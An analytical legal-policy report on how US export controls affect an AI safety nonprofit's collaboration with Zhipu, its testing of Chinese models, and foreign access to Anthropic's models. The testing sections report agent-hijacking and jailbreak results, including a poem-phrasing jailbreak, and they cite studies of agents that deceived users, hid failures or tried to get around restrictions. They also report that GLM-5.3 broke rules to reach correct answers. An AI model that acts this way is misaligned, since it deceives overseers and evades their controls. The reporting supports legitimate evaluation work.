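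Support includes "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist one of these users or uses, so it can include advice that contains no technology subject to the EAR. BIS added the military-intelligence restriction in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021), which implemented part of the 2018 export-control statute.

The exclusions for published material and fundamental research offer less protection against the restrictions on supporting military intelligence. Section 744.6 expressly applies them to a separate set of restrictions on chipmaking but has no matching provision for this support. If the nonprofit helped a Chinese military-intelligence unit apply a published safety method, that help could be a prohibited service even though anyone may read the method. Posting the paper publicly is different because the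 nonprofit is not performing a service for the unit. That distinction is sensible, but the section does not state it.

BIS listed Zhipu for advancing China's military modernization, but the listing alone does not make the company a military-intelligence user. In the EAR, that term covers intelligence and reconnaissance organizations of armed forces or a national guard. But the restriction would apply if the nonprofit knew that Zhipu wanted its advice for a system to support such an organization.

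BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending the limits on support to cover military users and a wider range of intelligence users. The text in force in August 2026 did not include that change. If BIS adopted it, the nonprofit would also have to check whether Zhipu itself was a military user before giving it any help.

### Why the Berman Amendment doesn't solve the problem

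The Treasury bases many of its sanctions on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Berman Amendment bars the government from using that law to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. The protection may cover only finished work, which is why the NeurIPS episode left it unclear whether peer review is protected. A published safety report would have a strong claim to protection, but new advice written for an SDN could be a prohibited service.

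The amendment does not automatically apply to the EAR, which rests on the 2018 export-control statute. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the amendment as a limit that the EAR lacks. BIS takes a similar position in its guidance on organizations on both the Entity List and the SDN list. An export to one of them needs whatever license its Entity List entry requires, even if Treasury's rules exempt the transaction.

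The closest equivalent in the EAR is the exclusion for published material, alongside a separate one for printed books, newspapers and similar items. The main difference is that the published-material exclusion depends on public access. A finished but confidential report on how to train a safer model might count as informational material under sanctions law, but the nonprofit would still need a license under the EAR to send it to Zhipu if it contained unpublished technology.

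The plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed in June 2026 try to use the sanctions argument against a Commerce Department order that restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. They argue that the models and their answers are informational materials. The Harvard Law Review essay calls that description arguable. Even a court that accepted it would still have to decide whether a limit in one statute should restrict an order that Commerce issued under another.

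### The joint paper with Zhipu

The nonprofit can write a joint paper with Zhipu without a license if both sides intend to publish the work and are free to do so. They can exchange drafts, discuss results and answer reviewers' comments. The nonprofit should get the plan to publish in writing at the start and refuse any term that lets Zhipu keep the findings as trade secrets.

Material that will not appear in the paper needs a separate check. For example, the paper might report scores on a private benchmark without disclosing the questions or code. Sending Zhipu a draft that includes the scores would be fine, but sending the scoring code could require a license. So could sending details that the developer of an American model supplied in confidence.

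Zhipu might ask the nonprofit to delay the paper until Zhipu has fixed a flaw in its model. A voluntary wait should be acceptable, because BIS dropped a proposed requirement to publish without delay after a commenter pointed out that papers are delayed for many harmless reasons. A contract that forbids publication until Zhipu agrees is riskier, since it could count as a restriction for as long as it lasts. The nonprofit can offer to wait while keeping the right to publish whenever it chooses.

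Publishing material first often removes the need for a license. Suppose the nonprofit left a long technical appendix out of the paper for lack of space. If it posts the appendix on its public website, it can then email the same file to Zhipu without a license, because the file is already available to everyone.

Posting the appendix would be a bad solution if it contained prompts that reliably make many models explain how to produce a dangerous pathogen, because the prompts would help anyone who wanted to misuse those models. But when researchers withhold methods or results because of security concerns, BIS treats the withheld information as subject to the EAR, while the rest of the project keeps its exclusion.

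The nonprofit could then publish the main paper and, if the prompts are EAR99, share them privately with an unlisted university. It would probably need a license to send them to Zhipu, even if Zhipu's model were among those at risk and the company wanted to fix it. The EAR would allow the nonprofit to publish the prompts, but the restriction on sending them to Zhipu is a reason to apply for a license or describe the flaw without the working prompts, rather than to publish them.

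The researchers may discover the danger only after exchanging several drafts. Deciding then to withhold the appendix does not make the earlier exchanges unlawful, because BIS does not apply the change retroactively. But the nonprofit would need to remove the appendix or get a license before sending Zhipu another draft.

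## Testing models made by listed developers

The nonprofit can test Zhipu's open models without asking or telling the company. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and its successor, GLM-5.3, in August, and anyone can download the weights of either. But a test often leads to contact with the company, such as a bug report or an offer of help, and some of that contact is an export.

### What Zhipu receives at each step

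| Step | What Zhipu receives | Does it need a license? |
|---|---|---|
| Download the open weights | Nothing | No |
| Query Zhipu's own online service | Every prompt and attached file | Not for ordinary questions, but yes if a prompt contains unpublished software or technology that the EAR covers |
| Publish the results | The same report as everyone else | No |
| Send unpublished findings | The findings and any attachments | Not if the research exclusion applies; otherwise yes, if they include technology or software |
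| Supply test software | A program | Yes, unless an exclusion applies, as it does for most public code |
| Help to repair a fault | Advice, and perhaps code or data | Yes for unpublished technology or software |

The nonprofit needs no export license to download the weights, because the Entity List restricts what goes to Zhipu and the weights come from Zhipu. The same would be true if Zhipu emailed the nonprofit a private file. According to the National Law Review, GLM-5.2 has an MIT license, an open-source license that lets anyone copy, change and pass on the material. The original weights should therefore count as published, and the nonprofit can share them with colleagues abroad.

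Testers are most likely to export something by accident when they query Zhipu's own service. Asking the model for a nerve-agent recipe to see whether it refuses reveals no technology, but pasting in a private evaluation program for debugging sends software to Zhipu. Coding agents may upload whole files from the tester's computer as they work, which makes such exports easy to overlook. Quoting the confidential design of an advanced chip in a prompt is more serious, because that information might need a license for any recipient in China.

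If the nonprofit runs the weights on servers it controls, its prompts never reach Zhipu, which could otherwise train its next model on the private test questions. Using an American cloud company that already hosts the model is less work, but the nonprofit should check what the host shares with Zhipu, which can be hard to find out. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, discusses the license for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Hosting businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially, and their customers might never see the terms.

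A bug report that GLM-5.2 answers a dangerous question when the user phrases it as a poem describes the model's behavior and is probably not technology. The risk grows if the tester attaches the private script that writes the poems, or explains which change in training would fix the fault. If Zhipu keeps a project in a public repository, a code correction that the nonprofit posts there is visible to everyone and should count as published, but sending the same correction to a private repository is an export of software.

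Helping with a repair is the hardest step to keep within limits, because each answer tends to lead to a more detailed question. The nonprofit must also consider the ban on supporting military intelligence. Whether the ban applies depends partly on what the nonprofit knows. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models with an annex titled "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force" (the force is part of the Chinese military). The nonprofit should read that annex before it offers Zhipu any help.

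A developer's status can also change during a project. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese firms that copied American models on an industrial scale, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. The dispute centered on Moonshot, which denies that copying explains Kimi K3's performance. If BIS listed Moonshot, a tester could keep using weights it had already downloaded, but might need a license to send the company a private report.

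### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

The American government's main tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, so the same department restricts exports to Zhipu and tests its models. A White House plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results.

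| Model | Published | What CAISI tested | Result on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Capability, cost, security, safeguards and censorship | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Capability and censorship | Below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on software and hacking tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Capability and cost | Similar to GPT-5, about eight months behind |
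| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Capability, security and safeguards | Similar to GPT-5.2, about six months behind |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Hacking ability, with Britain's AI Security Institute | Well below the best American models at hacking |

The six-month figure for GLM-5.2 comes from comparing the two models' release dates, because CAISI named the comparable model but gave no lag in months.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most useful guide for the nonprofit, because it covers a listed developer and describes the setup in detail. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud-based servers rather than querying Zhipu's service. It used the compressed version that Zhipu seems to serve to users, and reproduced two of Zhipu's published scores to check its setup. The nonprofit could copy this design without sending Zhipu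 anything, although it would need to rent powerful chips.

To assess security, CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. It used the best of 31 publicly known attacks to try to make each model carry out four malicious tasks in a simulated office. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept adapting its attacks. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than other open models, though fewer than closed American ones.

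The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a browser component but stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the biology was correct, so the results don't show how much the answers would help someone build a weapon.

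CAISI ran the American models with their developers' additional filters on, while GLM-5.2 had no protection beyond its own training. The comparison is fair for someone who downloads GLM-5.2, but it may be unfair to Zhipu's online service, where the company can add its own filters.

The DeepSeek models did much worse in 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's instructions. Since GLM-5.2 completely resisted public hijacking attacks, a tester should not assume that one Chinese model's weaknesses apply to the next.

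Some of CAISI's other reports contain little about safety. CAISI (2026) ran no safety or security tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured censorship but not jailbreaks or hijacking. Kimi agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party talking points in the test in Chinese and 7 percent in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the effect.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 without waiting for its weights, which limited the tests they could run. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's launch, before the date Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. The two institutes ran only selected tests because of what they called the model's "hosting setup", and did not identify the host. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while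 the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

### How CAISI estimates the lag

CAISI has to compare models tested on different sets of tasks. It uses a method from educational testing that treats each model as a student with ability *θ* and each task as an exam question with difficulty *δ*. The model's chance of solving the task is *σ(θ − δ)*, where *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the ability equals the difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the results, then looks for the date when the best American models had the same ability as the Chinese model.

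On CAISI's scale, every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tasks. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included private ones that DeepSeek could not have trained on. But the trend is less certain than the size of the gap. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's finding of a widening gap with an independent index on which the gap held fairly steady.

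Estimates for hacking also vary. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, depending on task length. NIST later estimated a gap of about four months for GLM-5.3. Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. These estimates measure only capability, so a model that is six months behind could be safer than its American rivals or much less safe.

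### Whether CAISI shared its findings

In its reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI did not mention giving the developers any findings privately, though it may still have contacted them. The developers can read the published results, but CAISI keeps its hijacking test and safeguard questions private, so Zhipu cannot run them to find out exactly which requests its model should have refused.

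CAISI works much more closely with American companies. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government testers examine models before release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do.

### Other tests from 2025 and 2026

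Several outside groups tested GLM-5.3 in the autumn of 2026. Irregular, an AI security company, gave the model 13 simulated multi-stage attacks to carry out, and it completed three at least once. It refused none of the offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The same article cites a Reuters count of at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived users, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operator's control.

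In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a commercial interest in that comparison, but Irregular's result also suggests that GLM-5.3's safeguards do little to stop hacking.

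Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, and so reached correct answers by breaking the rules. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular found these violations in tests separate from the simulated attacks. An outside tester who records only the final score would overestimate the model's skill and miss the violations. The nonprofit should therefore keep and read full transcripts, at least for a sample of tasks.

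Chinese groups have also examined GLM-5.3, though their best-publicized trial measured its usefulness. Researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several security companies worked with Zhipu to look for flaws in real software. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that they found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 projects. This is strong evidence that the model can find bugs, but little evidence about whether it refuses dangerous requests. The trial was also not independent, because Zhipu took part in it.

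### What outsiders cannot see

Open weights let a tester study the model's internal workings or retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, which is not possible with most closed models. But they reveal little about how the developer made the model. NVIDIA's documentation for GLM-5.2 lists the size, collection and labeling of the training data as "Undisclosed". If the model behaves well in a test, the tester cannot easily tell whether Zhipu trained it to be honest in general or trained it on similar questions.

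Some faults appear only under conditions that the tester has to guess. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, according to Just Security. Ordinary coding tests would not include those topics. The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

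Outsiders also see a model later than its developer does. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time Zhipu knew far more about the model's dangers than outsiders who might have wanted to prepare for them. It may now have stronger models that no outsider can test.

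Downloaded weights also don't include the safeguards on Zhipu's own service. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Zhipu described systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and promised to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. To check those systems, the nonprofit would have to query the service, which requires care over the prompts it sends.

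A fuller evaluation would need models before release and versions without safeguards, which is roughly what CAISI gets from American companies. It would also need records of the training data and methods, the results of Zhipu's internal tests, and time with the staff who ran them. American export rules would not stop Zhipu from giving the nonprofit any of this, although Chinese law might. The nonprofit could still reveal its own unpublished methods through its questions. Zhipu would probably ask for a confidentiality agreement, and the nonprofit would have to keep its right to publish.

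CAISI and the nonprofit OpenMined are working on ways to evaluate a model while keeping data confidential, which might help with part of the problem. In principle, these methods could let Zhipu keep its weights secret and a tester keep its questions secret. But if the tester had to install its private test software on Zhipu's computers, that would still be an export of software to a listed company.

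### Publish, seek a license or tell a government

Suppose the nonprofit tests GLM-5.2 and finds that wording requests a certain way makes the model give detailed answers about dangerous viruses. The nonprofit has the test scores, a description of the weakness, 200 prompts that exploit it, and an idea for retraining the model. It wants Zhipu to fix the problem.

**Publishing** is legally the simplest course. The report reaches both Zhipu and the companies that have built products on GLM-5.2, which might never see a private message to Zhipu. The nonprofit can also warn Zhipu privately, say 30 days earlier, if it plans to publish all the details and keeps the right to do so. Security researchers usually handle software flaws in a similar way.

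The drawback is that criminals can read the report too. This matters less with an open model because, according to the House committee, anyone determined to misuse GLM-5.3 can already remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. But using a prompt takes less skill than retraining a model, and the same prompt might work on closed models whose safeguards users cannot remove. The nonprofit should test the prompt on closed models before deciding.

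A license would let the nonprofit send Zhipu the prompts and the retraining method without publishing them. But BIS reviews applications for Zhipu with a presumption of denial, and the benefit would be smaller than with a closed model, because Zhipu could fix its online service and its next release but not the copies people have already downloaded. An application makes the most sense if the weakness is serious, also affects Zhipu's newer models, and is too dangerous to describe in public.

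**Telling a government** is easy if the government is American, because giving CAISI the prompts in the United States is not an export to Zhipu. CAISI could confirm the result and warn other developers, or it might do nothing for a long time. The former State Department official saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. The official also proposes using test results to justify restrictions on Chinese models, so Zhipu might think a tester that reports to Washington is gathering evidence against it.

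Giving the prompts to Britain's AI Security Institute would be an export to Britain. If the prompts are EAR99, the export ordinarily needs no license, unless the nonprofit knows that the institute will forward them to Zhipu.

For this finding, the nonprofit should publish the scores and a general description of the weakness, much as CAISI does, and give the 200 prompts to CAISI. Zhipu's engineers will then know where to look and can probably find similar prompts themselves. The nonprofit can publish the retraining idea too, unless it would also help someone make a model more dangerous.

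## Giving foreign researchers access to American models

The nonprofit also wants Zhipu's researchers to run safety tests on a leading American model, so that the two teams can compare results. Most leading American models are closed, so users send questions to the developer's servers through a website or an API, which lets their programs call the model.

The legal question is whether a model's answer to a foreign researcher counts as an export. For years BIS treated access to a model as a service outside the EAR. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order taking the opposite position on two Anthropic models and withdrew it 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

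### The traditional answer

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that a foreigner who uses software on an American server receives no export unless technology or source code passes to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June. BIS reasoned similarly about rented computing power, saying in guidance quoted by WilmerHale that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

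A hosted AI model seems to fit this reasoning. The researcher types a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

However, the traditional answer covers only use of the model, not everything a user might obtain through it. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) warns that remote access to controlled technology can still be an export. For example, if a developer connected its model to a folder of confidential chip designs, a foreign user who got the model to display them would receive technology.

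### The order against Anthropic

On June 12, shortly after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about both models. Fable 5 was Anthropic's most powerful public model at the time. Mythos 5, a stronger related model with looser safeguards, was not available to the general public.

The letter required an individual license before Anthropic gave any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times (2026). Because Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, it shut both models down for everyone within hours.

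The dispute began with a jailbreak of Fable 5 that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, reportedly brought to officials' attention. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much less serious jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the company, this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

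On June 26 Lutnick partly relaxed the order with a second letter, in which he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a license to "certain trusted partners" named in an annex, to those partners' foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. The partners were more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

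Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that the second letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Read literally, the letter let Anthropic's foreign engineers return to work on Mythos 5 but not on Fable 5, the model whose safeguards had started the dispute.

The department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. Mythos 5 stayed restricted to selected organizations. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported that Anthropic was working with the government to add international partners.

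### Was the order lawful?

One of the two provisions that Lutnick's letter cited, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A model unusually good at finding software flaws could plausibly qualify, but the department may not have followed the interagency and public-notice process that the same section requires. Four members of Congress from both parties asked about this in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

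According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. He said is-informed letters do not need the sign-off that license decisions do. That may be true of these letters in general, but it doesn't answer the question about a statute with its own procedure.

The other provision was § 744.22 of the EAR, the military-intelligence rule, which lets BIS require a license for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for seeing that risk. But the order covered every foreigner, including a safety tester in London. The government could reply that Anthropic had no reliable way to tell a London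 tester from a Chinese intelligence officer using a false name, though that is a better argument for identity checks than for a worldwide ban.

BIS has often used is-informed letters to restrict chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found nothing new in the use of such a letter, but called the directive's breadth unprecedented.

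Neither provision makes the use of a hosted model an export. The letter covered sending the model abroad and releasing it to foreign nationals, but the weights stay on the server when someone queries Fable 5. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. Someone who asks Fable 5 to correct a program learns very little about how the model works.

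The Harvard Law Review essay compares a hosted model to object code (compiled programs). The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is most useful for foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. For the tester in London, the critics have to argue instead that Anthropic sends no program at all.

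The government might also cite distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of doing this. If a rival can copy many of a model's abilities from its answers, keeping the weights secret gives only partial protection. But BIS does not treat a compiled program as source code just because someone could laboriously reconstruct the source. Distillation also takes far more answers than an ordinary safety test produces, so the argument supports limits on bulk use better than a ban on individual researchers.

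The government's strongest argument probably concerns the model's output. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that a model's answers might count as "technology" if they are necessary to develop or use tools for cyberattacks. If Mythos 5 writes a working attack for a foreign user, that user has clearly received something. The government could then defend a complete ban as the only way to prevent such answers when people can get around the filters.

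This would make the case depend on how well Anthropic's filters worked, which the two sides disputed. The letter also restricted the models as a whole, without identifying any dangerous category of answer or any controlled item that the answers would help build.

A policy argument also supports the order. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology." An intelligence service that wants to break into a network may not care whether it has the weights if it can use the model to find a way in. That is a serious reason to control access to some models, but Congress wrote the export-control statute around the transfer of items.

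Not all of Anthropic's possible defenses were strong either. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the company could have relied on the exclusion for published software, but Fable 5 probably did not count as published, because anyone could use it but nobody outside the company could copy it or pass it on.

On the texts alone, the critics have the better argument about ordinary questions to a hosted model. The order was easier to defend as applied to foreign employees who handle the weights, because they have access to the technology itself. But Rozenshtein warns that barring those employees could exclude some of the people best able to fix the safeguards.

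### What happened to outside safety testing

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, along with the American government and several private organizations. The June 12 order had no reported exception for this work. It applied to British government testers, and would also have applied to a French researcher on a work visa at an American evaluation group. American testers who used the ordinary service lost access too, because Anthropic had turned the models off for all customers.

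The shutdown kept outside researchers from testing Fable 5 while officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Researchers could have helped settle the question by trying the jailbreak on the model themselves.

The trusted-partner list did little to help foreign evaluators because, according to Chatham House, every partner on it was American. An American evaluator could let its foreign staff use Mythos 5 only if it was on the list. Semafor and Axios did not publish the names in the annex, so it is unclear whether the partners included METR, an American nonprofit that tests leading models, or any other independent safety group. Neither outlet reported whether UK AISI kept some form of access, stopped its tests or asked for a license.

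UK AISI worked with Mythos 5 and by September had published a report on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" involving the model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to UK AISI to test, although comparable American organizations had access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes this as the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch.

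The export controls had ended two months earlier, so they cannot directly explain the decision. Anthropic gave no public reason. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist, though OpenAI had let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier. The EU's cybersecurity agency had just begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks.

Foreign evaluators therefore depend on two decisions, one by the American government and one by the developer. A University of Surrey paper published after the June order recommends guaranteeing access through agreements between governments rather than relying on commercial contracts. Such an agreement could protect UK AISI's access, but a private research group abroad would still need an invitation.

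### The lawsuit, the bill and the November rule

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On June 23, it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (TNW, 2026). The company dropped the lawsuit once Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its own law firm. The court never decided whether the order was lawful.

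Congress may settle part of the question. In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items the EAR covers, as well as their export (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

According to Freshfields, the bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. Read literally, this could cover a Chinese citizen in California who queries a model on a server in Oregon. But the bill would not itself require any licenses. BIS would first have to write rules on which items and users to restrict, and the sponsors mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips.

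The Senate version may not affect hosted models, because it deals with cloud infrastructure services and a chatbot that answers questions may fall outside that term. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes the term as too narrow.

Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that BIS does not already have this power. According to WilmerHale, BIS had pushed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. This is good evidence, but not proof, since Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt.

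BIS then acted without the bill. Its November rule on data centers departs from its earlier guidance that renting out computing power was outside the EAR, but BIS (2026) presents it as a rule about chips and servers. As of early December, no published BIS rule appears to require a license simply because a foreign researcher asks a hosted model a question.

BIS could still send another letter. In July Kessler told Congress that the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if companies did not follow a June executive order. That order asks developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. The process is formally voluntary, but developers now have a strong reason to take part.

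Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable approach, in which BIS would publish a control in a temporary category of the control list and tell all developers which technical features concern it. A foreign evaluator could then at least see in advance which models it might lose access to.

### Giving Zhipu access

The nonprofit's first obstacle is the developer's own rules. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic said it would not serve companies more than half owned by businesses based in China or other places where it doesn't sell its products, wherever those companies operate. The nonprofit would break rules like these by lending Zhipu its login, whether or not the EAR required a license. It would need the developer's written permission, which it seems unlikely to get. Semafor reported that American officials were concerned that Anthropic had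 given Mythos to a partner with much weaker links to China than Zhipu's, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider.

Even with permission, Zhipu faces a problem that most foreign users do not, because it is on the Entity List. If the American model wrote a new program for a Zhipu researcher, that program might need a license even if it was EAR99 and only scored a chatbot's answers. The older BIS opinions would not help much, because they assume that the user receives no technology or source code.

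The table below applies only if BIS has not sent an is-informed letter about the model and the developer agrees to the access. The entries on model-written code and private training details are inferences from the general rules.

| What the researcher receives | Researcher at an unlisted Chinese university | Zhipu researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers from a hosted model | No license on the traditional view | No license on the traditional view |
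| New source code written by the model | Usually no license if EAR99 | May need a license |
| Private details of how the developer trained the model | Usually no license if EAR99 | License needed if they are technology |
| A copy of closed weights | Ordinarily no license | License needed |
| A copy of published open weights | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |

The easiest solution is to study an American open model instead. Zhipu can download the weights itself, and both teams can run the same published tests on their own computers.

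If the study needs a closed model, the nonprofit can run the tests and publish the model's answers. Zhipu can suggest questions, since receiving them exports nothing. But the nonprofit should choose a limited set that fits the study. If it ran every question Zhipu sent, it could collect training data for Zhipu's next model, and the closed model's developer would almost certainly object. The nonprofit should also read the answers before publishing them, in case one contains a working attack.

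The nonprofit's Chinese colleague is in a better position than Zhipu's staff. Anthropic's ownership rule does not exclude a Chinese citizen who works for an American organization in the United States, and on the traditional view the colleague's questions are not deemed exports. Another order like the one in June could end that access within hours. If the developer could separate users by nationality, only the colleague and other foreign staff would lose the model. Otherwise the whole team would lose it, perhaps halfway through the study. The nonprofit should save complete transcripts as it works and run the same tests on an open model that nobody can switch off.

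## Applying for a license, including for chips and computing power

Suppose the nonprofit decides that Zhipu needs the 200 dangerous prompts and the private script that scores a model's answers. It doesn't want to publish either, and no exclusion fits, so it has to ask BIS for a license. Anyone can apply for free, but when the recipient is a company like Zhipu, officials start from a presumption of denial.

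### How an application works

BIS's *Part 748* covers requests for classifications and advisory opinions as well as license applications. The nonprofit can classify the script itself or ask BIS to do it. The classification matters even for a listed recipient, because an item named on the control list may face a second review policy. If the nonprofit isn't sure whether an exchange needs a license, it can ask for an advisory opinion. Under its regulations, BIS has 14 days to classify an item and 30 to issue an opinion.

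Applicants file through SNAP-R, BIS's online system. BIS estimates that the form takes about half an hour. Most of the work is in writing the supporting letter, which has to explain what the item is, who will use it and for what.

BIS usually refers applications to the Defense, Energy and State departments, which have 30 days to recommend approval, denial or conditions. If they disagree, the case moves up through a series of committees and can in theory reach the president. The regulations allow 90 days for the whole process, not counting certain delays, such as the time BIS spends checking on the foreign recipient.

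In the 2023 fiscal year, BIS handled 37,943 applications in an average of 38 days and denied about 2 percent. Those figures are a poor guide to the nonprofit's chances because most applications don't involve a listed company. The approval rate was also well below 98 percent, since BIS returns many applications without a decision. Processing has slowed since then. Miller & Chevalier link the slowdown in 2025 and early 2026 partly to staff turnover and a long government shutdown, but give no new average processing time. The nonprofit should allow several months for a decision.

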